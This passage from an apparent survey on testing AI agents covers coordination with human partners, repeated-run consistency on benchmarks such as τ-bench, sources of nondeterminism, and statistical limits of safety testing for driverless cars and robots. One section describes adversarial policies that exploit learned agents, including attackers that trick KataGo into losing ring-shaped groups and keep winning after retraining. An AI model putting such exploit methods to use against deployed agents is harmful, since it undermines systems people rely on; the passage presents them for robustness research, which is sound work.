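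These studies show progress, but they don't measure the remaining gap against a common standard. Zhang, Liang and colleagues ranked agents against one another, with no human partner for comparison. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) had 40 people play 60-second games and found that they generally scored lower with agents than two agents did together, because some participants had little experience of the game. That standard is too strict, since a beginner can't play as well as an agent, whoever the partner is. It is fairer to compare agents with human partners. CoMeDi met that standard in one kitchen, and some of the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained with a simulated person had already outscored pairs of people. An agent can therefore be a better partner than a person in one kitchen but a poor partner elsewhere.

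### Opponents who look for a weakness

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2019) studied how agents fare against opponents that deliberately search for their weaknesses, using two-player games between simulated robots. The agents under attack had learned by self-play over 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers froze each agent and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. This opponent could only move its own body and could not change the other agent's network or sensor data. It won reliably, often with movements that looked random and uncoordinated.

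*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) used the same approach against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the group. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, which showed that the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

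A player can be this strong on average and still have such a weakness because a win rate reflects only the games that take place. Suppose a program loses whenever a game reaches a certain kind of position, which happens in one self-play game in a million. Fixing the flaw would raise its self-play win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so training provides almost no incentive to fix it. But an opponent who can steer every game into that kind of position will beat the same program every time.

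Self-play is unlikely to uncover the flaw, because both players misjudge the position in the same way. If a program rates its ring as safe, its copy will too, and is unlikely to attack it. Searching further ahead helps less than one might expect, because the same faulty network evaluates the positions that the search finds. The flaw matters only if an opponent can reach a position that exposes it through legal moves, and in Go the attacker chooses half of the moves.

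KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this worked. After more training against KataGo's December 2023 version, an older attacker won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer added positions from this attack too. Another retrained attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo now searched 65,536 positions per move. The new rings were larger or had a different pattern of stones inside, which would make little difference to a human player. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, did not stop newly trained attackers either.

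The defences lowered the attackers' win rates compared with those against the original program, and the paper suggests that the retraining may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But a tester who replayed only the old attack would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Each new version of an agent therefore needs to be tested with an attacker trained against that version.

### Repeating the same task

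An agent can also surprise people when its partner and task stay the same. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that includes Mei Davis and her water bottle, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the one that works, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

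If an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An agent with a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt will fail at least once in eight attempts on more than half of the tasks, giving it a pass^8 of about 0.43. An agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 0.9. These are the lowest and highest pass^8 values possible for that average. A value near 0.43 means that failures can happen on any task, while a value near 0.9 means that they are confined to particular tasks, which a developer can identify and hand over to a person.

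Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k of the successes by the number of ways to choose k of the attempts. With four successes in five attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10 = 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, but that method gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

In 2024, the best model tested, GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate inconsistency from lack of ability, because tasks the agent never solves lower both figures.

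Repeated attempts in τ-bench are not completely identical. The user simulator's wording varies from one conversation to the next, so pass^k reflects both the agent's own randomness and its sensitivity to how customers phrase things. (Whether simulated customers behave like real ones is a separate question.)

### Consistency of models in 2026

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests web research and work with files, and from the airline section of τ-bench. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, and four successes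 out of five give 0.36.

Consistency was low for every model. Accuracy rose steadily over two years, but an overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well models predict their own success, improved only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. From run to run, agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a weak model that fails every time gets a perfect score.

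*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 on 100 programming tasks, again with five runs each. These tasks involve no simulated customer, so differences between runs come from the agent and the computers that run it. A run earns full credit only if the code change meets all of an expert's criteria. The table shows the four highest-scoring of the seven models.

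| Model | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved a larger number of tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra had more tasks that it solved in every run. Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore be the better choice for a user who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra for one who has to rely on a single attempt.

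An overall score can hide this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent of the seven models on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 percentage points. Yet its average over all 100 tasks was the most stable, with a margin of only 0.4 points between repetitions of the whole benchmark, because good and bad runs cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same effect. In repeat runs of 50 tasks, recorded successes tended to get worse and recorded failures better, while the average hardly changed. Of the 24 tasks that agents passed at least once, they passed only 12 every time.

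Everyday work would probably produce less variation than the programming benchmark, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are difficult for current models, and easy tasks leave little room for inconsistency. However, they excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user would count such a run as a failure.

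### Why a "deterministic" model gives different answers

Some of this variation comes from the random sampling of words, which developers can turn off by setting the "temperature" to zero. The same prompt often still produces different text at this setting, even though the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) and should therefore produce the same text each time.

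The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

A language model computes its probabilities from very long sums, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor can work through whole sums. When the batch is small, the software may split one sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then combine the parts. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a probability. If two tokens are almost tied,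 this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text then builds on a different word.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one example, two runs produced the same text until the next word could be "know" or "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know".

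One small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition varied across the 12 set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Models that reason at length varied more than the others because a longer text has more places where two tokens are nearly tied. When Yuan and colleagues did the calculations with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation almost disappeared.

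Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) removed the effect in a different way. The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct versions of the answer. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Thinking Machines then rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

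The experiment also contradicted the common explanation that the variation comes from the unpredictable timing of parallel cores. With the batch unchanged, the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. The server's output is therefore determined by the full set of requests it is handling, but a single user does not know the others. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem as common in November 2026, in both commercial services and research.

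Nobody has worked out how much of the inconsistency described in the previous section comes from rounding. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer this setting, so random sampling also contributed.

Repeatable output lets testers reproduce a failure, but it does not make the agent's behaviour much easier to predict. With the order of addition fixed, every user who sends the same prompt about Feynman gets the same answer. The two phrases are still almost tied, though, and a slightly different prompt could produce the other. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are sensitive to such rewording, even though most handle technical faults well, such as a tool that stops responding.

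### Differences from ordinary use

The Overcooked experiments held the agent fixed, so they show clearly that the mismatch between partners caused the collisions. But most participants were strangers who played for only a minute or so, while a worker may share a bench with the same robot for months. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 time steps, partly to see how well agents adapt to a partner during a game. Many earlier studies had used 400 or 600 time steps. Even four minutes is too short to show whether people eventually learn to work around an agent's habits, as some of Carroll and colleagues' participants began to do, or to take advantage of them, as pedestrians might with a cautious car.

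Unlike most members of the public, attackers in the laboratory can play any number of games against a frozen copy of the agent. But millions of people interact with a widely used agent, and only one of them has to find a weakness and publish it.

Repeated-run tests also reset everything between attempts. τ-bench, for example, restores the shop's original database before each conversation. In a real shop, a mistaken refund stays in the records and can affect what the agent does for the next customer. Attempts may not be independent either. If a supplier changes the model overnight, thousands of conversations can go wrong in the same way the next morning, and a pass^k measured the week before would not predict it.

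Five runs per task are also too few to detect rare failures. An agent that fails once in 100 attempts will pass all five runs about 95% of the time. If it handles 1,000 conversations a day, it will fail about ten customers daily.

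## What a finite number of tests can prove

A tester who sees five clean runs has learned little. More runs help, and a short calculation shows how much.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure probability that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

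(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without failing, a tester can state with 95% confidence that it fails in at most about 3/n of runs. This bound is about 0.3% after 1,000 runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. The approximation is too rough for five runs, where the exact formula gives 45%. If one of many runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

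The 95% means that if the agent's true failure probability were above the bound, the agent would pass every test at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the failure probability has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to American roads. Crashes there killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and 3/p is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A fleet of 10,000 would need only six weeks, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). By February 2026, Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human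 driver.

Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, and the table gives the miles needed to answer each with 95% confidence. The number of miles in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no such event, that the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
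| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row gives the minimum distance, and few cars that deserve to pass would do so. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. To have a 90% chance of causing none, it would have to be about 28 times safer than a human driver.

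The argument was not new in 2016. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the paper mentions neither of its two predecessors in aerospace, which appeared almost a quarter of a century earlier.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, that the tests resemble real use, and that the agent stays the same. Runs are not independent if, for example, 1,000 simulated runs cover 100 situations ten times each and the agent always responds to a situation in the same way. The 900 repeats then add no information, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. The tests don't resemble real use if the test miles are easier than the miles in service. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) notes that a company could collect miles on empty roads, where no other road user challenges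 the car's decisions.

### Telling a rare failure from none

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, put the difficulty as a comparison between two cars. One never causes an accident, and the other causes one with probability p per hour, where p is below 0.1. A tester observes a car for 1/p hours. The chance that the second car has a clean record is

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻² ≈ 0.135

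and for small p it is close to 37%. Whenever this happens, the tester has the same data for both cars, so any fixed procedure for judging the data must give both the same verdict.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argue that society will demand a rate 1,000 times lower from self-driving cars. At 30 miles per hour, a car that met this target would be expected to have one fatal accident every 30 billion miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets it would take 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. The researchers propose that developers instead prove that a car's planner obeys formal rules of careful driving.

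Their human rate works out at 3.3 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, about three times the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and this higher baseline cuts the required mileage to about a third. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that the human baseline varies a great deal with conditions and that companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their vehicles look safer.

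### Why nobody can test every sequence

Sampling can miss rare failures, but even a simple simulation can have too many possible sequences of events to test them all. Suppose a simulated street has five pedestrians, and at each step each of them stands still or moves in one of four directions. That gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations per step. Over 100 steps, there are 5^500 possible sequences, or about 10^349. A computer that had run a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27.

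Many of these sequences are equivalent for the purposes of the test, so their number matters less than it seems to. For example, whether a pedestrian 50 m behind the car walks left or right makes no difference to the car. Testers therefore group situations into classes. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) groups them by yes-or-no features, such as whether there is oncoming traffic. With n features there are up to 2^n classes, but fewer if some features depend on others. Overtaking, for example, requires more than one lane.

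*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives an example from recordings of two people who wore motion sensors. It distinguishes 14 activities, six angles of tilt and three levels of intensity, which makes 252 combinations, but only 78 occurred in the recordings. Some of the others may be physically impossible, and some may just be rare.

Grouping tests into classes works only if an agent that passes one test in a class would pass the others, and learned agents sometimes fail some of them. In the Go experiments, newly trained attackers beat KataGo with rings that a human player would have put in the same class as the old ones.

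Random sampling avoids this assumption because the 3/n bound does not depend on how many sequences exist. A million runs without a failure support an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate, whether the tester drew them from ten million possible sequences or from 10^349. Failures much rarer than one in n remain possible, however, and an opponent who can steer the agent towards one may make it happen often.

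### What undecidability rules out

Writers on software testing sometimes cite a more fundamental obstacle, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

No algorithm can tell, for every controller, whether it will ever cause a crash. For any program P, one can write a controller that first runs P with the car parked and then drives into a wall. This controller causes a crash if and only if P stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a controller will cause a crash could also tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

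Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct answer for every possible program. Engineers can still prove that a particular controller is safe, or use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

The theorem also does not apply to runs of limited length. If a test lasts 100 steps, each step takes a limited amount of computation, and only finitely many inputs are possible, a tester could in principle run every case and check the results. For the street with five pedestrians, the obstacle is the number of runs required, 10^349. A language-model agent that writes and executes its own programs is closer to the case the theorem covers, but a time limit on each program makes its runs finite too.

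### Situations that have not come up yet

Testers can estimate how often an agent will meet something new without listing everything that could happen. Suppose that 10,000 random runs contain many types of situation, and that 300 of these types occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run brings a new type is

types seen exactly once / number of runs = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

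To see why, suppose we remove one run at random. A tester who had seen only the other 9,999 would have a 3% chance of never having seen its type, because 300 of the 10,000 runs are the only ones of their type. The more obvious method sets each type's probability to its share of the runs, which gives zero probability to types that have not occurred. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the total probability of these unseen types the missing probability mass.

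According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Turing developed these estimators while breaking Enigma codes. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that even in the worst case, their average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n runs, or an error of roughly 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 runs.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the Good–Turing estimate also limits the risk of failure when no run has failed. A failure would be a new type of event, so it can't be more probable than all new types together. In the example this limit is 3%, much looser than the zero-failure bound of 0.03% for 10,000 runs. The estimate is more useful for judging how well the agent handles new situations. If 3% of future runs will involve new situations and at most 0.03% will fail, the agent will handle at least 99% of the new situations.

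The estimate depends on what counts as a type. If every pedestrian encounter belongs to one type, no encounter is new after the first. If the pedestrian's exact position and speed define the type, almost every run is new and the estimate approaches 100%. Pal and colleagues measured a stricter quantity, the share of situations whose type has fewer than five examples in the data. This share was about 95% for the motion sensors when types were finely divided. It was about the same for 275 hospital admissions classified by diagnosis, which is unsurprising for such a small sample. An agent may still succeed in situations with few or no examples, because learning can carry over from similar cases.

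A tester can also ask which types the data are very unlikely to have missed. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets at random until they own every coupon. A type that makes up 0.1% of traffic has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 random recordings. For the same chance of recording all of 1,000 such types, a tester needs about 9,900 recordings.

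### The heavy tail

Developers often fix a failure and then resume test driving. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argues that whether this works depends on how many kinds of failure there are. He compares two cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles.

Suppose two cars each encounter a surprise once per million miles on average. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, so with luck the engineers can fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so the same amount of testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing these 1,000 kinds raises the average distance between surprises from one million miles to 1.01 million. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events like these are so numerous that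 their total cannot be ignored.

Both cars have the same failure rate, and testing measures it equally well. Engineers can tell which kind of car they have from the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once by the miles driven. Over a billion miles without changes, either car would have about 1,000 surprises. Almost no kind of surprise would occur just once in the first car, but about 990 would in the second. The estimate for the second car is therefore 0.99 new kinds of surprise per million miles, so nearly all of its danger would remain after the engineers had fixed everything they saw.

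Koopman's numbers are invented, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide about it. His summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), says only that a heavy-tailed distribution "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) objects that earlier writers had neither defined the long-tail problem nor analysed its properties. It attributes the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events and the large number of variables needed to describe a traffic scene.

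The argument also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If training on one overturned lorry teaches the car to handle 50 related obstacles, 1,000 such fixes would remove 50,000 kinds and halve the second car's failure rate. How far fixes carry over has to be measured, and some of the evidence is discouraging. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is hard to correct in systems that learn the whole task from sensors to steering, though he calls this speculation.

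Simulation also helps, because engineers don't have to wait for a rare event to happen. Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on many varied videos, and can generate scenes its fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This could expose many failures early, but Waymo's description of the simulator gives no figures for how many it has exposed, and someone still has to think of requesting such a scene. Many surprises are also more ordinary. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. But if the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round.

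Koopman thinks nobody needs to catch every such case, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies already reduce that risk by having remote staff advise a car when its software is uncertain. This depends on the software detecting that it needs help, but learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### Using what was known before the test

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything the engineers knew before the first run. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed conservative Bayesian inference to include such knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires engineers to give a probability for every possible failure rate, and few could justify that much detail. The conservative version needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the car meets our design goal". It then uses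 the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this belief.

Suppose the design goal ε is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and the claim to be tested is that the car is no worse than a human (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). In the least favourable case, the car either just meets the goal, with probability 0.9, or is just worse than a human, with probability 0.1. The odds in its favour start at 9 to 1. Every mile without a death is slightly more likely for the good car than for the bad one, so after n such miles the odds are

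9 × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the initial confidence that the goal is met is only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same calculation gives 476 million miles.

After a failure, the method requires more miles of driving than others do. To claim a rate of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles when one death has occurred, engineers with 90% initial confidence would need 3.9 billion miles. A standard Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely would require 1.15 billion. However far the car drives without a death, this form of the method never supports a claim of a rate below the design goal, because the initial belief contains no information about lower rates.

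An engineer who is 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as a human. The 69 million miles raise that figure only to 95%, so most of the confidence comes from the initial belief, which needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest basing it on a simple fallback system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but they accept that obtaining beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want still needs research. They also assume that failures on different miles are independent, which may be only approximately true.

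### Statistics for chosen scenarios

Developers can avoid driving millions of uneventful miles by testing selected dangerous scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that such tests lack a principled rule for when to stop and do not reveal how much risk remains. Even full coverage of a list of scenarios leaves the failure probability unknown. To calculate it, a tester has to weight each type of scenario by its frequency in service:

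failure probability = sum over types of (frequency of the type × chance of failure in it)

Suppose 1% of encounters involve a pedestrian stepping out, and the car fails in 2% of these. In the other 99%, it fails once in 10,000. The overall failure rate is about 0.0002 + 0.0001, or three failures per 10,000 encounters. Tests can measure the failure rate for each type of encounter, but how often each type occurs has to come from records of real traffic.

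Selected scenarios are not always better than random driving at finding faults either. Suppose a tester has 1,000 runs and 100 types of scenario, and the car's only fault affects some runs of one type. Dividing the runs equally gives each type ten runs. If the type with the fault makes up 0.1% of real traffic, random driving would include it about once, so the selected tests are more likely to find the fault. If it makes up 20% of traffic, random driving would include it about 200 times and be more likely to find the fault. The faults that random driving finds also tend to matter more in service. Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite an old study of large IBM programs in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average, so fixing many of them would hardly have made the programs more reliable.

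A tester who concentrates on rare failures can still estimate the overall failure rate if they correct for how often each run would occur naturally. The simulation experiments on failure search use this correction.

### Encounters the simulator cannot produce

More simulated runs reduce the error from chance. They do nothing about differences between the simulator and the world. Suppose the simulator cannot produce a share q of real encounters, perhaps because it has no model of a child on a scooter. If the agent fails with probability s in the encounters that the simulator can produce and u in the rest, then

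failure probability = (1 − q)s + qu

After n clean runs, the tester knows with 95% confidence that s is at most 3/n. The runs contain no information about u, which could be as high as 1. The guaranteed bound is therefore

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

and it stays above q however large n becomes. With q = 0.001 and a million clean runs, it is 0.000003 + 0.001, or about 0.001003. A tester who ignored the missing encounters would report 0.000003, which is more than 300 times too low as a guarantee. With a billion runs, the bound would still be just above 0.001. An agent with 1,000 encounters a day could then fail about once a day without contradicting the tests.

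The agent will probably not fail in every encounter that the simulator leaves out. If other evidence, such as trials on a closed track, shows that u is at most 10%, the bound falls to about 0.0001. Engineers can also reduce q by improving the simulator, which is the purpose of models like Waymo's.

They need real data to know how large q is. By the zero-failure rule, showing that q is at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 random real encounters, and the simulator must be able to reproduce every one. Showing that q is at most one in a million takes about three million. Each bound has a 5% chance of error, so a conclusion that combines a bound on q with the bound on s has only 90% confidence.

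The share q can also change with the agent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one driver's accident rate perfectly. A new driver occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses people and leads to a crash. The simulator does not model this confusion because the old driver never caused it, so its accuracy for the old driver does not guarantee accuracy for the new one.

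### When the agent changes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning software means driving the 30 billion miles again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. Even a requirement of 275 million miles is hard to meet if updates are frequent. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour covers 168 million miles in four weeks, so if the company updates the software every four weeks, no version drives far enough. Even if nobody dies, the upper bound on each version's death rate is 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

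Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that redesigning a car after a fatal crash may make the earlier data on deaths obsolete. Koopman adds that changes in the car's surroundings can have the same effect.

Discarding all earlier evidence after each update would be too strict, since most updates leave much of an agent's behaviour unchanged. How much of the evidence still counts depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In the example with 90% initial confidence, suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

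The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain that the case for the old version rested on a strong belief that it met the design goal, whereas the case for the new version rests on a weaker belief that it is at least as good as the old one. The same calculation applies to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

Developers can rerun their simulated tests on every new version, but they could not drive millions of miles on the road for each one. A long downward trend in failures does not mean that every update helped. If the latest update made the car more dangerous, a forecast based on the trend would stay too optimistic until new failures occurred.

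## Simulation experiments with scripted, random and goal-directed test agents

A tester can write a script for each simulated person, let the people act at random, or give them goals and rules from which a program works out their actions. Researchers at the University of Bristol have compared these methods in simulations of the table-building robot and of pedestrians in front of a car.

### A simulated co-worker with beliefs and plans

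If the simulated co-worker picks commands at random, the code that decides whether the table-building robot lets go of a leg hardly ever runs. To receive each of the table's four legs, the co-worker has to ask for it, wait for the robot, say that they are ready, and then satisfy all three sensors before a time limit runs out.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues therefore built the co-worker as a belief-desire-intention agent, a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human reasoning. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has chosen to carry out. A programmer writes a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of actions. For example, if the co-worker wants to start work and believes it should request two legs, it asks the robot for a leg. The request gives the agent representing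 the robot a new belief, which triggers one of that agent's own plans.

In the first stage of the method, the co-worker, the sensors and a simplified copy of the robot's control code are all agents of this kind. A "meta" agent gives the others a set of beliefs, and the program records their actions, such as asking for a leg, waiting for the signal, saying "ready" and looking at the leg. In the second stage, another program randomly chooses details such as how long the person speaks and how far the head turns, within set limits. The result is a script for the co-worker in a physical simulation that runs the robot's actual control code.

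There are 38 possible beliefs. Four set the number of legs to request, two set whether the person gets bored, and 32 set the sensor readings (eight combinations for each of four legs). Any subset can start a test, so there are 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, subsets to choose from. Araiza-Illan and colleagues chose subsets by hand, at random, and by reinforcement learning, which rewarded subsets that activated many of the agents' plans. The learning took three hours. For comparison, they also generated tests without beliefs by stringing together random commands.

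| How the tests were chosen | Tests | Tests in which the person was ready and the robot had to let go | Tests in which the robot closed its hand too near the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 | 12 |
| Beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| Beliefs chosen by learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Random commands | 100 | 1 | 20 |

All three ways of choosing beliefs produced tests that ran as much of the robot's code as any test could. Random commands ran less of it but revealed the most cases of the robot closing its hand too near the person's, which is the more serious danger.

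The same pattern appeared in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), which ran 160 tests for each of three methods. This time the methods included model checking, in which a program searches a simplified model of the task for a sequence of events that meets a stated condition. Tests from belief-desire-intention agents reached 92% of the code, more than the other two methods. The person requested four legs and was ready for at least one of them in 24 of these tests, 24 of the model-checking tests and none of the random ones. But the robot closed its hand too near the person's in 31 of the random tests, compared with four of the belief-desire-intention tests and two of the model-checking tests, probably because a person who ignores the procedure puts a hand in the wrong place more often. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control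 Code for Robots* (2015) had already concluded that exploratory and targeted tests have complementary strengths.

The case for using belief-desire-intention agents to find faults rests partly on another rule, that the robot must not release a leg when the person is not ready. Only the agents' tests found violations, two in the 65 tests that checked the rule. The 97 model-checking tests that checked it found none. This is weak evidence, because if two violations fell at random among these 162 tests, both would be among the 65 about 16% of the time.

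Some comparisons also make random testing look worse than it is. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compares 138 tests generated using such agents with 30 random tests. Nobody successfully asked the robot for a table leg in the random tests, so the monitors for three of the four requirements had nothing to check.

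Building the agents took about six hours and 348 lines of code, compared with 10.5 hours and 725 lines for the model checker's version of the same task. Their main limitation is that they finish reasoning before the physical simulation starts. The script can make the co-worker wait for the robot's signal, but the co-worker cannot form a new plan if the robot does something unexpected. Araiza-Illan and colleagues accept that robots that learn and adapt will need tests that respond during the run.

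### Pedestrians who respond to the car

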